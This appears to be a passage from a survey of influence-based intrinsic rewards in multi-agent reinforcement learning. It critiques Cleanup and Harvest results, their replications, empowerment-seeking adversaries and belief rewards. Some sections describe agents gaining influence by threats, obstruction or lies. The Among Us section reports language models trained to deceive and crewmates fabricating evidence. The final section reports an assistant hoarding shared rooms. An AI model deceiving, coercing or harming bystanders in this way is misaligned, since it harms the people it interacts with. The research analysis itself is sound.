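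## What influence rewards did in social dilemma games

Jaques and colleagues used a small environment called Box Trapped to check that the influence reward works as intended. One agent starts inside a closed box. The other starts outside, among apples that never run out, and has a special action that opens the box. An agent rewarded only for the apples it ate never opened the box once its training had settled. An agent that also received the influence reward opened it in 88 per cent of runs, usually within the first few steps, which left its partner plenty of time to eat.

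The influence reward rises sharply when the box opens, because the partner behaves differently once it can leave. An action that the influencer nearly always takes earns little, as the door example showed, but an agent can free its partner in most runs and still earn the reward if the timing varies. The KL reward for an action with probability $p$ cannot exceed $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. An agent that opens the box with probability 0.4 at each step opens it within four steps in 87 per cent of runs, and can earn up to 1.32 bits for doing so. An agent certain to open it on the second step would earn nothing.

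In this environment, the influencer gives up only a moment of eating to help its partner, and the partner takes nothing from it afterwards because there are always more apples. Opening the box is also the only obvious way to have a large effect on a partner that cannot go anywhere. The main experiments used two social dilemma games, Cleanup and Harvest, in which the agents compete for the same apples and must give up some reward to cooperate.

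### The rules of Cleanup and Harvest

In both games an agent earns one point for each apple it collects and sees only the part of the map around it. It can also fire a fining beam, which takes one point from the agent that fires it and 50 points from any agent it hits. Jaques and colleagues used groups of five agents.

Cleanup has an orchard and a river some distance apart. As *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) describes the game, pollution builds up in the river. Apples grow more slowly as pollution rises, and they stop growing above a certain level. Agents can remove pollution only at short range, so they have to leave the orchard to clean. Cleaning earns no points, and everyone in the orchard can eat the apples that result.

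In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are more apples nearby. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) uses a version in which an apple cannot grow back once there are no apples left near it. Suppose that leaving one apple uneaten leads to three more later, and that the five agents collect equal shares of them. The agent that held back gives up one apple and gets back 0.6, while the group gets three. Each agent does better by eating the apple, but if they all do so, apples stop growing in that patch.

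Jaques and colleagues reproduce Schelling diagrams for both games. The diagrams show how much reward an agent gets by cooperating or defecting, depending on how many others cooperate. An individual agent gets more by defecting, but even exploited agents get more than they would if everyone defected.

Cleanup is hard to learn for other reasons too. In *train_baseline might not working in cleanup environment*, GitHub user joonleesky (2019) asked the maintainers of an open-source version why every agent's reward stayed at zero. A commenter who calls what is evidently the influence study "my paper" replied that zero is the normal score for agents trained with A3C, the standard algorithm that Jaques and colleagues used. An agent cleaning the river cannot see apples appear in the orchard, and it gets a reward only after it has cleaned, walked to the orchard and found an apple. If one agent learns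 to clean, the others eat the apples before it arrives, and it eventually unlearns the habit.

### Influence through actions, messages and a learned model

Jaques and colleagues ran one experiment for each variant of the influence reward. The table gives the final collective reward, the sum of the five agents' task rewards. It also includes published scores for inequity aversion, an earlier method that penalizes agents when their rewards differ too much from the group's.

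| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| A3C, task reward only | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence estimated from a learned model | 392 | 588 |

All three variants beat the ordinary agents in both games, by 21 to 340 per cent. But the influence agents also had inputs or network parts that the ordinary agents lacked, which alone might have improved their scores. Jaques and colleagues therefore trained further groups with the same additions but no influence reward.

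The best evidence that the influence reward itself made a difference comes from comparisons with agents that did not receive it. In the experiment on actions, the comparison agents could see the others' actions even outside their normal field of view. This helped, but the influence agents eventually earned significantly more in both games. In the experiment on messages, the comparison agents had the same communication channel but learned to use it from the task reward alone. The influence agents learned faster and earned significantly more for most of training. In the last experiment, the comparison agents learned to predict one another's actions, which can improve a network even without an influence reward. They did better than the ordinary agents but worse than the influence agents.

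Jaques and colleagues report that influence agents beat the earlier inequity aversion scores of 275 and 750, but no single variant did so in both games. The learned model beat inequity aversion in Cleanup but scored below it in Harvest, and the variants based on actions and messages had the opposite results. A designer who had to choose a variant before knowing the game could not count on beating inequity aversion. Influence still has the advantage that agents do not need to see one another's rewards.

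The learned model's weaker result in Harvest may come from rewarding agents only for influencing others in view, which encourages the group to stay close together. Agents in Harvest need to spread out, because a group that crowds into one patch will strip it sooner. Jaques and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the experiments differ in other ways.

*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) compares the published learning curves for Cleanup and finds that inequity aversion was also faster than influence through actions, scoring about 250 after 160 million steps, compared with 200 after 300 million. The comparison leaves out the learned model, which had the highest final score.

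### An agent whose movements signalled apples

To find out how influence led to higher scores, Jaques and colleagues watched recordings of successful groups. In one Cleanup group, only one agent received the influence reward. It stood still except when going after an apple, while the other agents kept wandering as they waited for apples to grow.

This made its movements informative. At one moment of high influence, the influencer set off towards an apple that a second agent could not see. Since the influencer moved only when there was an apple to fetch, the second agent could infer that there was one in that direction, and its action probabilities shifted. At another such moment, an agent had been cleaning the river and could not see whether apples had grown. The influencer could see the whole apple patch and did not head towards it, which indicated that there were no apples to collect. Jaques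 and colleagues describe the influencer's behaviour as a binary code for whether apples were present, and report a similar effect in Harvest.

An influencer has good reason to develop such a code. If it wandered all the time, its movements would reveal little about where the apples were, and the others would have no reason to react to them. Standing still most of the time also makes movement rare, and rare actions that change another agent's behaviour earn the most influence reward. The others benefit because they learn about apples outside their view. The influencer may lose some apples to them, but the influence reward encourages it to share information that a selfish agent would keep to itself.

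The other agents may also have responded because they were rewarded for it. The recorded group had a single influencer, which suggests that the group used the best Cleanup setting, in which the influenced agents also received the influence reward. If so, they were rewarded for reacting to the influencer whether or not this led them to an apple. The code may still have been useful to them, but their reactions alone do not prove it. A better test would be to make the influencer move at random in a trained group and see whether the others collected fewer apples.

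### What the messages achieved

Jaques and colleagues expected influential messages to be useful because listeners can ignore messages that do not help them. In Cleanup, a group whose speakers learned what to send from the influence reward alone earned 166, compared with 89 for ordinary agents, which gives this expectation some support.

Jaques and colleagues also measured the speaker consistency of agents' messages, which is high if an agent always sends the same symbol when it takes a particular action, such as cleaning the river. Influence agents scored higher than the comparison agents. But consistency alone is weak evidence of communication, because Lowe and colleagues found that an agent's messages can match its own actions even when other agents ignore them.

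Another measure, the mutual information between one agent's symbol and another's next action, was close to zero among the comparison agents. Among influence agents it was high only in the steps where influence was at least average, and influence rose above its mean in fewer than 10 per cent of steps. For example, if a speaker had an influence of 1 bit in one step out of twenty and none in the others, its mean influence would be 0.05 bits, and only 5 per cent of steps would exceed it.

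Jaques and colleagues interpret this as selective listening, in which agents act on a message only when doing so benefits them. This is plausible in a game where apples are often out of sight but most steps require no new information. But the analysis covers only the steps where messages changed the listener's behaviour most, which makes a high result almost inevitable. The measure also uses the most closely coordinated pair of agents in each group, so it doesn't show that the whole group was communicating.

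More importantly, agents that were more strongly influenced by messages tended to earn more task reward across 100 combinations of training settings and random seeds. The correlation was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest ($p < 0.001$ for both). If the messages had mostly misled their listeners, the more influenced agents would probably have earned less.

A correlation across training runs can't show that the messages caused the higher rewards. With a poor learning rate, agents may learn neither to collect apples nor to respond to messages, so influence and reward will both be low. Suppose that half the runs fail, with influence and reward both at 0, and that both average 1 in the other half, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Even if influence and reward are unrelated among the successful runs, the correlation across all the runs is 0.67. Many runs do fail in Cleanup. Jaques and colleagues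 normalized the figures before correlating them, but that would solve the problem only if it removed the differences between runs.

Cause and effect could also be reversed, since an agent that is good at collecting apples may have more use for information about them. One could distinguish these explanations by replacing a trained group's messages with random symbols. If the listeners then earned less, the messages must have been helping them.

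### How much tuning and selection affect the scores

The figures in the table come from the best training settings that Jaques and colleagues found, each tested with five random seeds. They searched at random over settings such as the learning rate, and gave the ordinary agents an equally large search over the settings all methods share. But the influence agents had more settings to adjust, including the weight of the influence reward, how gradually to introduce it, and which divergence measure to use.

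Trying more settings gives a method more chances of a lucky result. If two methods were equally good and their scores varied randomly from one setting to the next, the best score from 100 settings would on average be 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.9 for the best of 20. This objection is less serious here because the influence agents kept their lead when Jaques and colleagues compared the five best settings for each method. The commenter in the GitHub discussion also wrote that the Cleanup baseline was unusually high because of a "super extensive" search, so the ordinary agents were not easy to beat.

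The Cleanup score of 190 came from a setting that also rewarded the influenced agents, so it does not show what rewarding the influencer alone would achieve. The best Harvest setting scored 1,073 without rewarding influenced agents. Jaques and colleagues did not use this reward in the other two experiments because it would have prevented the agents from learning independently.

Collective reward can also be misleading in Harvest. If one of the five agents never learns to collect apples, the other four face less competition and the patches last longer, so the collective reward can be very high. Jaques and colleagues call this a spurious solution, and they discarded every Harvest seed in which an agent failed to learn. This was a sensible way to avoid counting a training failure as cooperation, and earlier work had done the same. But someone who used the method would sometimes get such a group,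 so the failures are also part of its results. How much the exclusions affect the comparison depends on how many seeds were discarded for each method.

A high collective reward in Harvest does not by itself show that agents have learned restraint. In another version of the game, used in *Gossip Agents* (2026), the beam temporarily removes an agent from play instead of fining it. Agents learn to use the beam to remove competitors, and the apples last because fewer agents are eating them, not because any agent holds back. This could not have happened in quite the same way in the influence experiments, where the beam fines agents without removing them.

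### Equality, and agents left with nothing

To take account of how evenly agents shared the apples, Jaques and colleagues multiplied the collective reward by $1 - G$, where $G$ is the Gini coefficient:

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |e_i - e_j|}{2N \sum_i e_i}.$$

Here $e_i$ is the task reward of agent $i$ and $N$ is the number of agents. If five agents earn 80 points each, $G$ is 0 and the weighted score is 400. If four agents earn 100 each and the fifth earns nothing, $G$ is 0.2 and the score falls to 320. If one agent takes all 400 points, $G$ is 0.8 and the score is 80.

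The influence agents again had the highest final scores, so their lead did not come merely from a few agents taking more. But the weighting doesn't rule out that someone in a group earned nothing. If four agents earned 125 points each and the fifth earned none, the weighted score would be 400, the same as for the group where everyone earned 80. Reporting the lowest individual reward would show whether an influence group had left anyone out.

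This matters because a more obvious way to produce cooperation left some agents without reward. Jaques and colleagues trained agents on their own reward plus the sum of the other agents' rewards multiplied by a weight $\eta$. The best weight was 0.85 in both games, and these agents achieved a higher collective reward, as expected. But the rewards were extremely unequal. In every Cleanup group that scored more than 20 points in total, at least one agent earned zero or less.

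A division of labour would explain this result. With $\eta = 0.85$, an agent that cleans the river gets 0.85 points for every apple another agent eats, so it has little reason to eat any itself. The group gains because nobody wastes time walking between the river and the orchard. Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the designer wants. It may not matter which agent collects the apples if they are all parts of one company's system, but if each acts for a different person, some of those people get nothing.

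Agents trained on collective reward also often cope less well with unfamiliar social situations than agents trained on their own rewards, according to *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021). The influence scores come from agents playing with the partners they had trained with, so they don't show how well those agents would do with strangers. For example, an influencer that stands still to signal that there are no apples may be of little use to a partner that has never learned the signal.

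### Attempts to repeat the results

Vinitsky, Jaques and colleagues (2019) released code for Cleanup and Harvest in *An Open Source Implementation of Sequential Social Dilemma Games*. Other researchers could use it to check the influence results independently, though the code is not itself an independent check because Jaques helped write it.

joonleesky had difficulty even with the ordinary agents in Cleanup, whose rewards stayed at zero from about episode 390 to the end of a run of 20,000 episodes. The maintainers found a few bugs that may have contributed. joonleesky later reran inequity aversion, and at first the collective reward rose even sooner than in the original study. In a repeat with five seeds and the same settings, it took off in only one. This wasn't a test of the influence reward, but it shows how much an average over five seeds can conceal. One group that scores 500 and four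 that score zero have the same average as five groups that score 100.

In a master's thesis at Utrecht University, *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Heemskerk (2020) trained agents in both games with and without intrinsic rewards, including a combination of curiosity and empowerment. Heemskerk used PPO (proximal policy optimization) instead of A3C, and found no conclusive evidence that intrinsic rewards significantly changed the outcome. PPO did not succeed in Harvest at all. But Heemskerk did not tune the training settings, which matter a great deal in these games, so the result is only weak evidence that intrinsic rewards have no effect.

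Xiang, Cross and colleagues (2023) came closest to an independent test in *From Centralized to Self-Supervised*. They built influence agents with a learned model, following the design of Jaques and colleagues, and trained groups of five in both games using PPO. They tuned the settings for every method. In Cleanup, the influence agents did only marginally better than agents trained on the task reward alone, and about as well as curiosity agents, which earn a reward when their predictions about the environment are wrong.

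That last comparison raises a doubt about why the influence reward helps. Cleanup agents often fail because they never discover that cleaning leads to apples, and any reward that makes them try more things could help them discover it. If a curiosity reward works equally well, the benefit may have little to do with affecting other agents. Jaques and colleagues compared influence with other uses of the same inputs, but not with a reward for exploring.

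Xiang and colleagues also trained agents that could see one another's rewards and differed in how much weight they gave them. These agents did far better in Cleanup than the influence agents or the curious ones. They specialized more clearly in cleaning or eating and were better at their roles. Across all the groups, the amount of pollution removed had a correlation of 0.88 with the group's reward.

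In Harvest, Xiang and colleagues found no substantial difference between the influence agents and most of the others, whereas in the original study influence through actions more than doubled the collective reward. Xiang and colleagues regard Harvest as a game in which everyone has an incentive to preserve the apples, but most other work treats it as a dilemma.

Different training lengths may explain the gap. Xiang and colleagues stopped after one million steps, while the original curves run to hundreds of millions, and Jaques and colleagues gradually increased the weight of the influence reward over as many as 350 million steps. A reward based on a learned model can't help much until the model predicts well. The results from Xiang and colleagues suggest that influence is not a quick way to teach cooperation, but they do not contradict the final scores in the table. No independent group appears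 to have published a full-length rerun with A3C to check those scores.

### How the games stand in 2026

Researchers still use both games, often with the same rules. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) keeps the one-point apples and the 50-point fines, and makes one version of Cleanup harder by having the cleaning beam fail half the time. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) report in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* that independent learners, which learn only from their own rewards, still fail to cooperate in Cleanup, in a version of Harvest, and in a game where some agents must pull a lever at a loss to themselves so that others can leave a room.

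Mohamed and colleagues address the problem that motivated the influence reward, which is that agents usually can't see one another's rewards. Each of their agents learns to predict its own reward from its observations and actions. It then applies this model to the other agents' observations and actions to estimate what it would have earned in their place. The agent uses these estimates in methods such as inequity aversion. In Cleanup, groups using inequity aversion with these estimates produced more than groups that saw the true rewards, and their worst-off agent got more than twice as much.

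This method needs more information than computing influence from a learned model, because during training each agent receives the others' observations as well as their actions. It also works best when all agents have the same goals. But it rewards an agent for how well the others are doing, which the influence reward does not measure.

Mohamed and colleagues also find the inequality that Jaques and colleagues noticed, with the most productive groups often leaving one agent with almost nothing. In their version of Harvest, seeing the true rewards led to the highest collective reward, but nearly all the extra apples went to a single agent. They therefore report the lowest individual reward and choose training settings partly by Nash welfare, which is based on the product of the agents' rewards and falls to zero if any agent gets nothing. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026)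 instead trains agents on a fairness objective and checks restraint directly by recording how long the apples in Harvest last. Early in training, the apples run out sooner as the agents learn to collect them efficiently, but later they last until the end of each episode.

Some recent work replaces trained networks with language models. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), a language model writes the programs that control ten Cleanup agents. The programs can cooperate because they are optimized as a group, but cooperation is still not in each agent's own interest. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) has leading language models play more open-ended versions of both games, in which each agent sees only its own apple rewards. None of the models fully resolves either dilemma. In Cleanup, some agents gradually leave the river cleaning to others, and one wrote in its notes, "I can rely on other agents'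 cleanup while focusing on harvesting."

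## Influence that harms, and rewards that count its effect on the other agent

An agent can earn the influence reward by threatening or misleading another agent or blocking its path, because the reward depends only on how much the other agent's action probabilities shift. Jaques and colleagues concede that "it may be possible to influence another agent in a non-cooperative way". They add that whether influence leads to cooperation may depend on the game and on how the designer weighs influence against the task reward.

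They also argue that coordination probably requires influence. For example, two agents carrying an object together must respond to each other's movements. But two agents fighting over the object would respond just as closely, so high influence doesn't show that agents are cooperating.

### When a listener can ignore harmful messages

Jaques and colleagues think that messages avoid this problem because a listener that learns only from its task reward can ignore any message that doesn't help it.

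This argument shows that the listener does better by following the message than by ignoring it, but not that it does better than it would without the speaker. Suppose an agent in Cleanup sends a particular symbol and then fires its fining beam at anyone who stays in the orchard. A listener that leaves to clean the river gives up, say, five apples, while one that stays loses 50 points. The listener learns to leave, and the speaker earns an influence reward for a threat. The speaker loses a point with each shot, but it may make up the loss by collecting more apples once someone else is cleaning. Jaques and colleagues don't report any such threats, but their argument doesn't rule them out.

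Lies are different, because a listener that believes them usually does worse and so has a reason to stop listening, but to do this it must be able to tell who is lying. Suppose ten speakers take turns telling a listener whether an apple is on the left or the right, and one of them always lies. If the listener can recognise the liar, it can do the opposite of what the liar says and lose nothing. If it can't, it will keep following everyone, because that leads it to the apple 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if it ignores them all. The liar will then have as much influence as the honest speakers. In the experiments by Jaques and colleagues, each agent's symbol had its own place in the list of messages, so listeners could learn which speakers to trust.

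Even over many meetings, the argument can also fail if the listener's policy is frozen, so that it no longer learns. If a listener learned during training that a symbol means "apple on the left", it will keep turning left whenever it receives that symbol. A new speaker could then mislead it indefinitely without losing influence.

### Game adversaries that seek influence

Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, designed computer-game adversaries from the same three quantities as the companion characters described earlier. The adversary picks the action with the highest expected value of

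$$\alpha_A\,\mathcal{E}_A + \alpha_P\,\mathcal{E}_P + \alpha_T\,\mathcal{E}_T.$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_A$ is the adversary's own empowerment, and $\mathcal{E}_P$ is the player's. $\mathcal{E}_T$ is transfer empowerment, the most information that the adversary's actions can carry about what the player will sense. The standard weights on these three quantities are 0.5, −0.5 and 0.1, with a horizon of three steps. The adversary doesn't learn. A program calculates the three quantities exactly in a small dungeon where the adversary and the player take turns.

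Guckelsberger and colleagues say that an adversary that considered only transfer empowerment would move closer to the player. Jaques and colleagues summarise the result as agents that tend to stay near the player. This happens on an open floor, where an agent has to be nearby to affect what the player senses. But another level had three turrets that the adversary could fire by stepping on distant triggers. There, transfer empowerment was highest on and around the trigger for whichever turret could hit the player. A reward for influence leads an agent to wherever its actions can affect the other agent, which may be far away from it.

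The harm came mainly from the negative weight on the player's empowerment. In an arena surrounded by lava, an adversary that could only walk approached the player and blocked its movements. When it could also push, it pushed the player into the lava and blocked the way back. When Guckelsberger and colleagues also let it heal the player, the adversary still pushed the player into the lava, then healed it just enough to keep it alive, leaving it too weak to get out. Keeping the player alive but trapped gave the adversary something to control while limiting the player's options. When the researchers reduced the weight on the adversary's own empowerment, it let the player die.

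Injuries would not normally reduce what a player can do within three steps, so the researchers made a character's actions fail more often as its health fell. Damage therefore lowered the player's empowerment immediately. A player with one of its four health points left could act successfully only a quarter of the time.

Guckelsberger and colleagues demonstrated these behaviors on a few levels and did not measure how often the adversary defeated players. But the demonstrations support the objection that influence is not helpful in itself. The companions and adversaries both seek influence over the player, and whether this helps the player depends on whether they try to raise or lower the player's empowerment.

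### Influence on another agent's next state

The reward in *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, mentioned earlier, depends on an agent's effect on another agent's next state. The influence of agent $i$ on agent $j$ is

$$C^{ij} = I\big(S^j_{t+1};\, A^i_t \,\big|\, S^i_t = s^i_t\big),$$

the mutual information between agent $i$'s action and agent $j$'s next state, given agent $i$'s current state. Each agent's total reward is the team's task reward plus a weight $\alpha$ times the sum of its influence on the others. The method, called SCIC, calculates this influence as if the agent picked its actions uniformly at random, using a neural network that predicts the other agent's next state.

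The calculation averages over all the actions an agent could take, so the reward depends on the agent's situation and not on which action it takes. If an agent can open or shut a door in front of another agent that walks forward either way, the first agent earns one bit whichever it does. As with the uniform weighting described earlier, it has no immediate incentive to break a habit of opening the door.

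An agent can still earn more influence reward over several steps by obstructing its partner. If it opens the door and the partner walks out of reach, the influence ends after one step, whereas keeping the door shut can earn it one bit on every step. The test episodes lasted up to 25 steps with a discount factor of 0.95, so the discounted total could reach 14.5 bits. The small weight on influence protects the partner. The best weight in the experiments was 0.01, so 14.5 bits would add less than 0.15 points. If the team gets one point when the partner reaches its goal, opening the door is clearly better.

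The tests used teams of predators chasing prey, robots moving to separate landmarks, and agents spacing themselves evenly along a line. Agents trained with SCIC generally earned more reward than those trained with the influence reward on actions or with MADDPG, a standard method in which agents use one another's observations and actions during training but not afterwards. The advantage was small with four predators, and with three agents on the line SCIC did about as well as PMIC, a 2022 method that encourages mutual information associated with good collaboration and discourages mutual information associated with poor collaboration.

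*Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* uses an influence reward with no term for whether an effect is positive, though it describes the reward as leading agents to states where they can affect each other positively. In its tests, the whole team shared one task reward, so an agent that held back a teammate also lowered its own reward. The results suggest that influence can help a team find useful situations to explore, as long as something else teaches the agents what to do in them.

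### Rewarding an agent for being responsive

van der Heiden and colleagues reward the agent that responds. They were concerned that agents trained together come to expect certain behaviour from their partners and stop watching what the partners actually do. Their version of transfer empowerment measures how much agent $k$'s action could affect agent $j$'s next action:

$$\mathcal{E}^{k \to j}(s_t) = \max_{\omega}\, I\big(a^j_{t+1};\, a^k_t \,\big|\, s_t\big).$$

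The maximum runs over hypothetical policies $\omega$ for agent $k$, and agent $j$ changes its own policy to increase the result. In the earlier door example, when an agent opens the door 90 per cent of the time, its action shares only 0.21 bits of information with its partner's response. The transfer empowerment is still 0.53 bits, the amount they would share if the agent opened and shut the door equally often. Two agents can therefore settle into a helpful routine without losing the reward, as long as agent $j$ would still react if agent $k$ did something different.

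In one test, a speaker that cannot move tells a listener which landmark to go to. The easy version has three landmarks and three symbols. The hard version has six landmarks, only five symbols, and six obstacles the listener can't see. In another test, three agents must reach three different landmarks without colliding. The table gives percentages and also includes joint empowerment, which is based on all agents' combined actions. DDPG is a version of MADDPG in which agents do not share information during training.

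| Training method | Easy messages: target reached | Hard messages: target reached | Hard messages: obstacles hit | Navigation: success | Navigation: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 32.0 | 30.1 | 60.8 | 69.3 | 50.0 |
| MADDPG | 92.0 | 40.5 | 49.4 | 80.5 | 53.3 |
| Influence reward | 88.0 | 31.5 | 51.2 | 61.9 | 70.3 |
| Transfer empowerment | 91.1 | 61.1 | 31.1 | 89.9 | 43.3 |
| Joint empowerment | not tested | not tested | not tested | 95.9 | 13.3 |

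Transfer empowerment made no real difference when each landmark had its own symbol, but it helped a lot when the listener had to interpret less obvious messages. Joint empowerment did best in navigation. It is low when agents have little room to manoeuvre, so rewarding it gives them a reason to keep apart. In a driving simulator with three cars, adding joint empowerment to MADDPG cut collisions from 12.7 to 5.6 per cent at junctions and from 31.9 to 12.4 per cent on a road with obstacles. The figures include no measure of variation between training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

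The influence reward led to the most collisions in navigation, 70.3 per cent compared with 53.3 for MADDPG. Agents may have gained influence by getting in each other's way, since an agent heading straight for another forces it to change course. But van der Heiden and colleagues did not investigate the cause, and the influence reward may instead have made the task harder to learn.

They acknowledge that their own reward doesn't distinguish good reactions from bad ones either, and they rely on the shared task reward to select strategies that also solve the problem. Where agents have different interests, a reward for responsiveness could make matters worse. Jaques and colleagues' defence of messages assumes that the listener learns only from its task reward. A listener that is also rewarded for reacting may keep following a speaker that misleads it.

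### Influence on another agent's expected return

A reward can distinguish help from harm only if it measures how well the other agent is doing. In *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) compared a reward that lacks such a measure with one that includes it. Both are designed for teams whose agents would have difficulty finding the task's reward by exploring separately.

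Exploration via information-theoretic influence (EITI) rewards agent 1 for making agent 2's next state $s_2'$ more likely than it would otherwise have been:

$$r_{\text{EITI}} = \log \frac{p(s_2' \mid s_1, s_2, a_1, a_2)}{p(s_2' \mid s_2, a_2)}.$$

The numerator depends on agent 1's state and action, whereas the denominator averages over them. Suppose a door opens only while agent 1 stands on a switch, which it does half the time, and agent 2 is trying to walk through. If agent 1 is on the switch, agent 2 gets through with probability 1 instead of 0.5, so the reward is one bit. If agent 1 is off the switch, agent 2 gets stuck with probability 1 instead of 0.5, so the reward is again one bit.

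Exploration via decision-theoretic influence (EDTI) multiplies a similar comparison by $V_2$, the total reward that agent 2 can expect from the new state onwards:

$$r_{\text{EDTI}} = u_2 + \gamma\left(1 - \frac{p(s_2' \mid s_2, a_2)}{p(s_2' \mid s_1, s_2, a_1, a_2)}\right) V_2(s_1', s_2').$$

The term $u_2$ is a curiosity bonus that agent 2 gets for reaching states it has rarely visited, and $V_2$ includes its future bonuses and task reward. Suppose $V_2$ is 10 if agent 2 gets through the door and 2 if it gets stuck. If we ignore the bonus and the discount factor, agent 1 gets $0.5 \times 10 = 5$ for opening the door and $0.5 \times 2 = 1$ for keeping it shut. EDTI therefore rewards helping more, but it still gives a small positive reward for obstruction.

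The formula can also penalise harm if the door is less reliable. Suppose agent 2 gets through nine times in ten when agent 1 is on the switch, and one time in ten when it is not. Agent 1 then earns 3.2 on average for being on the switch and −3.2 for being off it, which are exactly the amounts by which each choice raises or lowers agent 2's expected return. The negative average comes from the rare occasions when agent 2 gets through while agent 1 is off the switch, because agent 1 then receives a large penalty for having made that outcome less likely. If the door were perfectly reliable, agent 2 would never get through while agent 1 was off the switch, so the penalty would never be applied.

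This matters most when agent 1 usually helps. If the door is perfectly reliable and agent 1 opens it 90 per cent of the time, agent 1 earns $0.1 \times 10 = 1$ for opening the door and $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$ for shutting it. EDTI then favours obstruction, as the influence reward does, because the helpful outcome was already expected. With the less reliable door, its average reward would be 0.64 for opening the door and −5.76 for shutting it. A designer could correct the problem by calculating the change in expected return over all possible outcomes, instead of scoring only the outcome that occurred.

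Wang and colleagues tested both rewards in a maze called Pass. Two agents start in the left room, and a switch in either room opens the door between them. One agent must hold the door open for the other, which must then do the same in return. The team gets 1,000 points when both are in the right room. Agents with EITI or EDTI learned the task much faster than agents with the other methods that solved the maze. Agents with the influence reward from Jaques and colleagues, even with an added curiosity bonus, did not learn it in the 9,000 training updates.

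A larger maze, Secret Room, shows why agent 2's prospects matter. A switch on the left opens the doors to three rooms on the right, and a switch inside each room opens that room's door. Only one room leads to a reward, so only two of the six pairs of switch and door are useful. After 7,400 updates, EITI still assigned equal value to all three doors, while EDTI assigned clearly higher value to the two useful pairs, and the EDTI agents did better. In tasks where every interaction leads towards a reward, such as two agents pushing a heavy box together, EITI did better than EDTI because it has less to estimate.

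EDTI requires much more information than the influence reward. During training, agents need access to one another's states, actions, curiosity bonuses and value functions, which predict future reward. An influence reward based on a learned model needs only the others' visible actions. Jaques and colleagues suggested, as future work, that agents could develop "empathy" by simulating how their actions affect another agent's value function. The designer would then have to obtain that value function, and no ready-made one exists for people.

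A designer who already has the other agent's value function could add it directly to the reward. Wang and colleagues tried this in Pass, and those agents did not find the solution. The other agent's value rises and falls for many reasons, including its own discoveries, so agent 1 could learn little from this signal about its own contribution. EDTI may therefore be useful for crediting help even when the other agent's interests are known. But both agents in these tests shared a team reward, and Wang and colleagues did not test whether EDTI would restrain an agent that could gain by harming another.

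### Rewarding messages that move beliefs towards the truth

In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained language models to play a version of the game Among Us. Four crewmates carry out tasks in a small grid of rooms while one imposter tries to kill them unnoticed. When a crewmate finds a body, the players discuss who did it and vote to eject someone. The crewmates win if they eject the imposter or finish their tasks.

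The argument that messages are a safe form of influence is weaker in this game, because one speaker has a reason to lie and the listeners don't know which one. A crewmate that ignored every message would be safe from the imposter's lies, but it would also miss what the other crewmates had seen.

Before the discussion and after each message, the program asks every living crewmate whom it would vote for. It adds up the probabilities that they give to the true imposter, $q$:

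$$B_t = \sum_k \pi^k(q \mid \tau^k_t),$$

where $\tau^k_t$ is everything crewmate $k$ has seen, done and heard so far. The speaker's reward is the change in this sum, $B_t - B_{t'}$, since the previous survey. If a message moves three crewmates' probabilities from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the sum rises from 0.9 to 1.5 and the speaker earns 0.6. If the message instead lowers the first two to 0.1 each, the speaker loses 0.3. The influence reward would be positive in both cases, because both messages changed how the listeners would vote.

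The belief reward can have the right sign because the program records who the imposter is. Sarkar and colleagues use the same record to train listening, by teaching each crewmate to give the true imposter a higher probability after each message. They acknowledge that the designer has to choose the question that matters for each task. This approach works in a game about a single hidden fact, but many conversations have no such question with a recorded answer.

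Without this training, crewmates won less than 20 per cent of games, whether the language model had 1.5 billion or 7 billion parameters. The smaller model won about twice as often when trained with all the rewards as when trained only on the game's own rewards. Most of this gain came from learning to listen. Adding the speaking reward made a relatively small difference, and crewmates often shared their suspicions even without it. The result is therefore good evidence for teaching agents to interpret messages, but weaker evidence for rewarding influence on beliefs.

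Sarkar and colleagues then trained imposters with the speaking reward reversed, rewarding them for making crewmates less sure of the truth. The imposters learned to sound like crewmates and to accuse whoever accused them. Crewmates who had not seen the murder tended to support other players' claims, which sometimes helped the imposter. After the two sides had trained against each other for several rounds, the crewmates' win rate settled between 51 and 56 per cent, depending on the training run, so the deception did not make the discussions useless.

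An earlier setup, in which all the crewmates learned together, produced a much higher win rate without discussion. The crewmates sometimes stopped speaking and voted out the imposter, who was the only player still talking. This strategy won nearly every game at first, but it would fail as soon as an imposter also kept quiet. Sarkar and colleagues prevented it by freezing one crewmate's policy, so that the others could not rely on a shared convention.

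The crewmates also lied, often inventing whatever evidence against the true imposter was most likely to persuade the others. The speaking reward encourages this because it depends on whether listeners end up with the right belief, so a crewmate that has guessed correctly gets the same reward for a convincing invention as for an accurate report. If it has guessed wrong, its invention helps to eject an innocent player, and it learns of the mistake only through a lower reward. Sarkar and colleagues consider such lying potentially dangerous outside the game and suggest training for truthfulness as well. In Among Us, a program could check a claim such as "Player Green is leaving Room (0,1)" against the record of the game, but most conversations have no complete record.

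## When one agent's gain in options is another's loss

In the experiments with helpers so far, everyone else in the environment was either someone the helper served or an opponent. The helpers in Tag reduced the chasers' chances to catch the recipient, as they were meant to, and the resource game had no agents besides the two consumers. Homes and offices also contain people who have nothing to do with the helper's task. Yang and colleagues give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to meet. The assistant can cause this problem without detecting or aiming for it, because its reward doesn't depend on the team.

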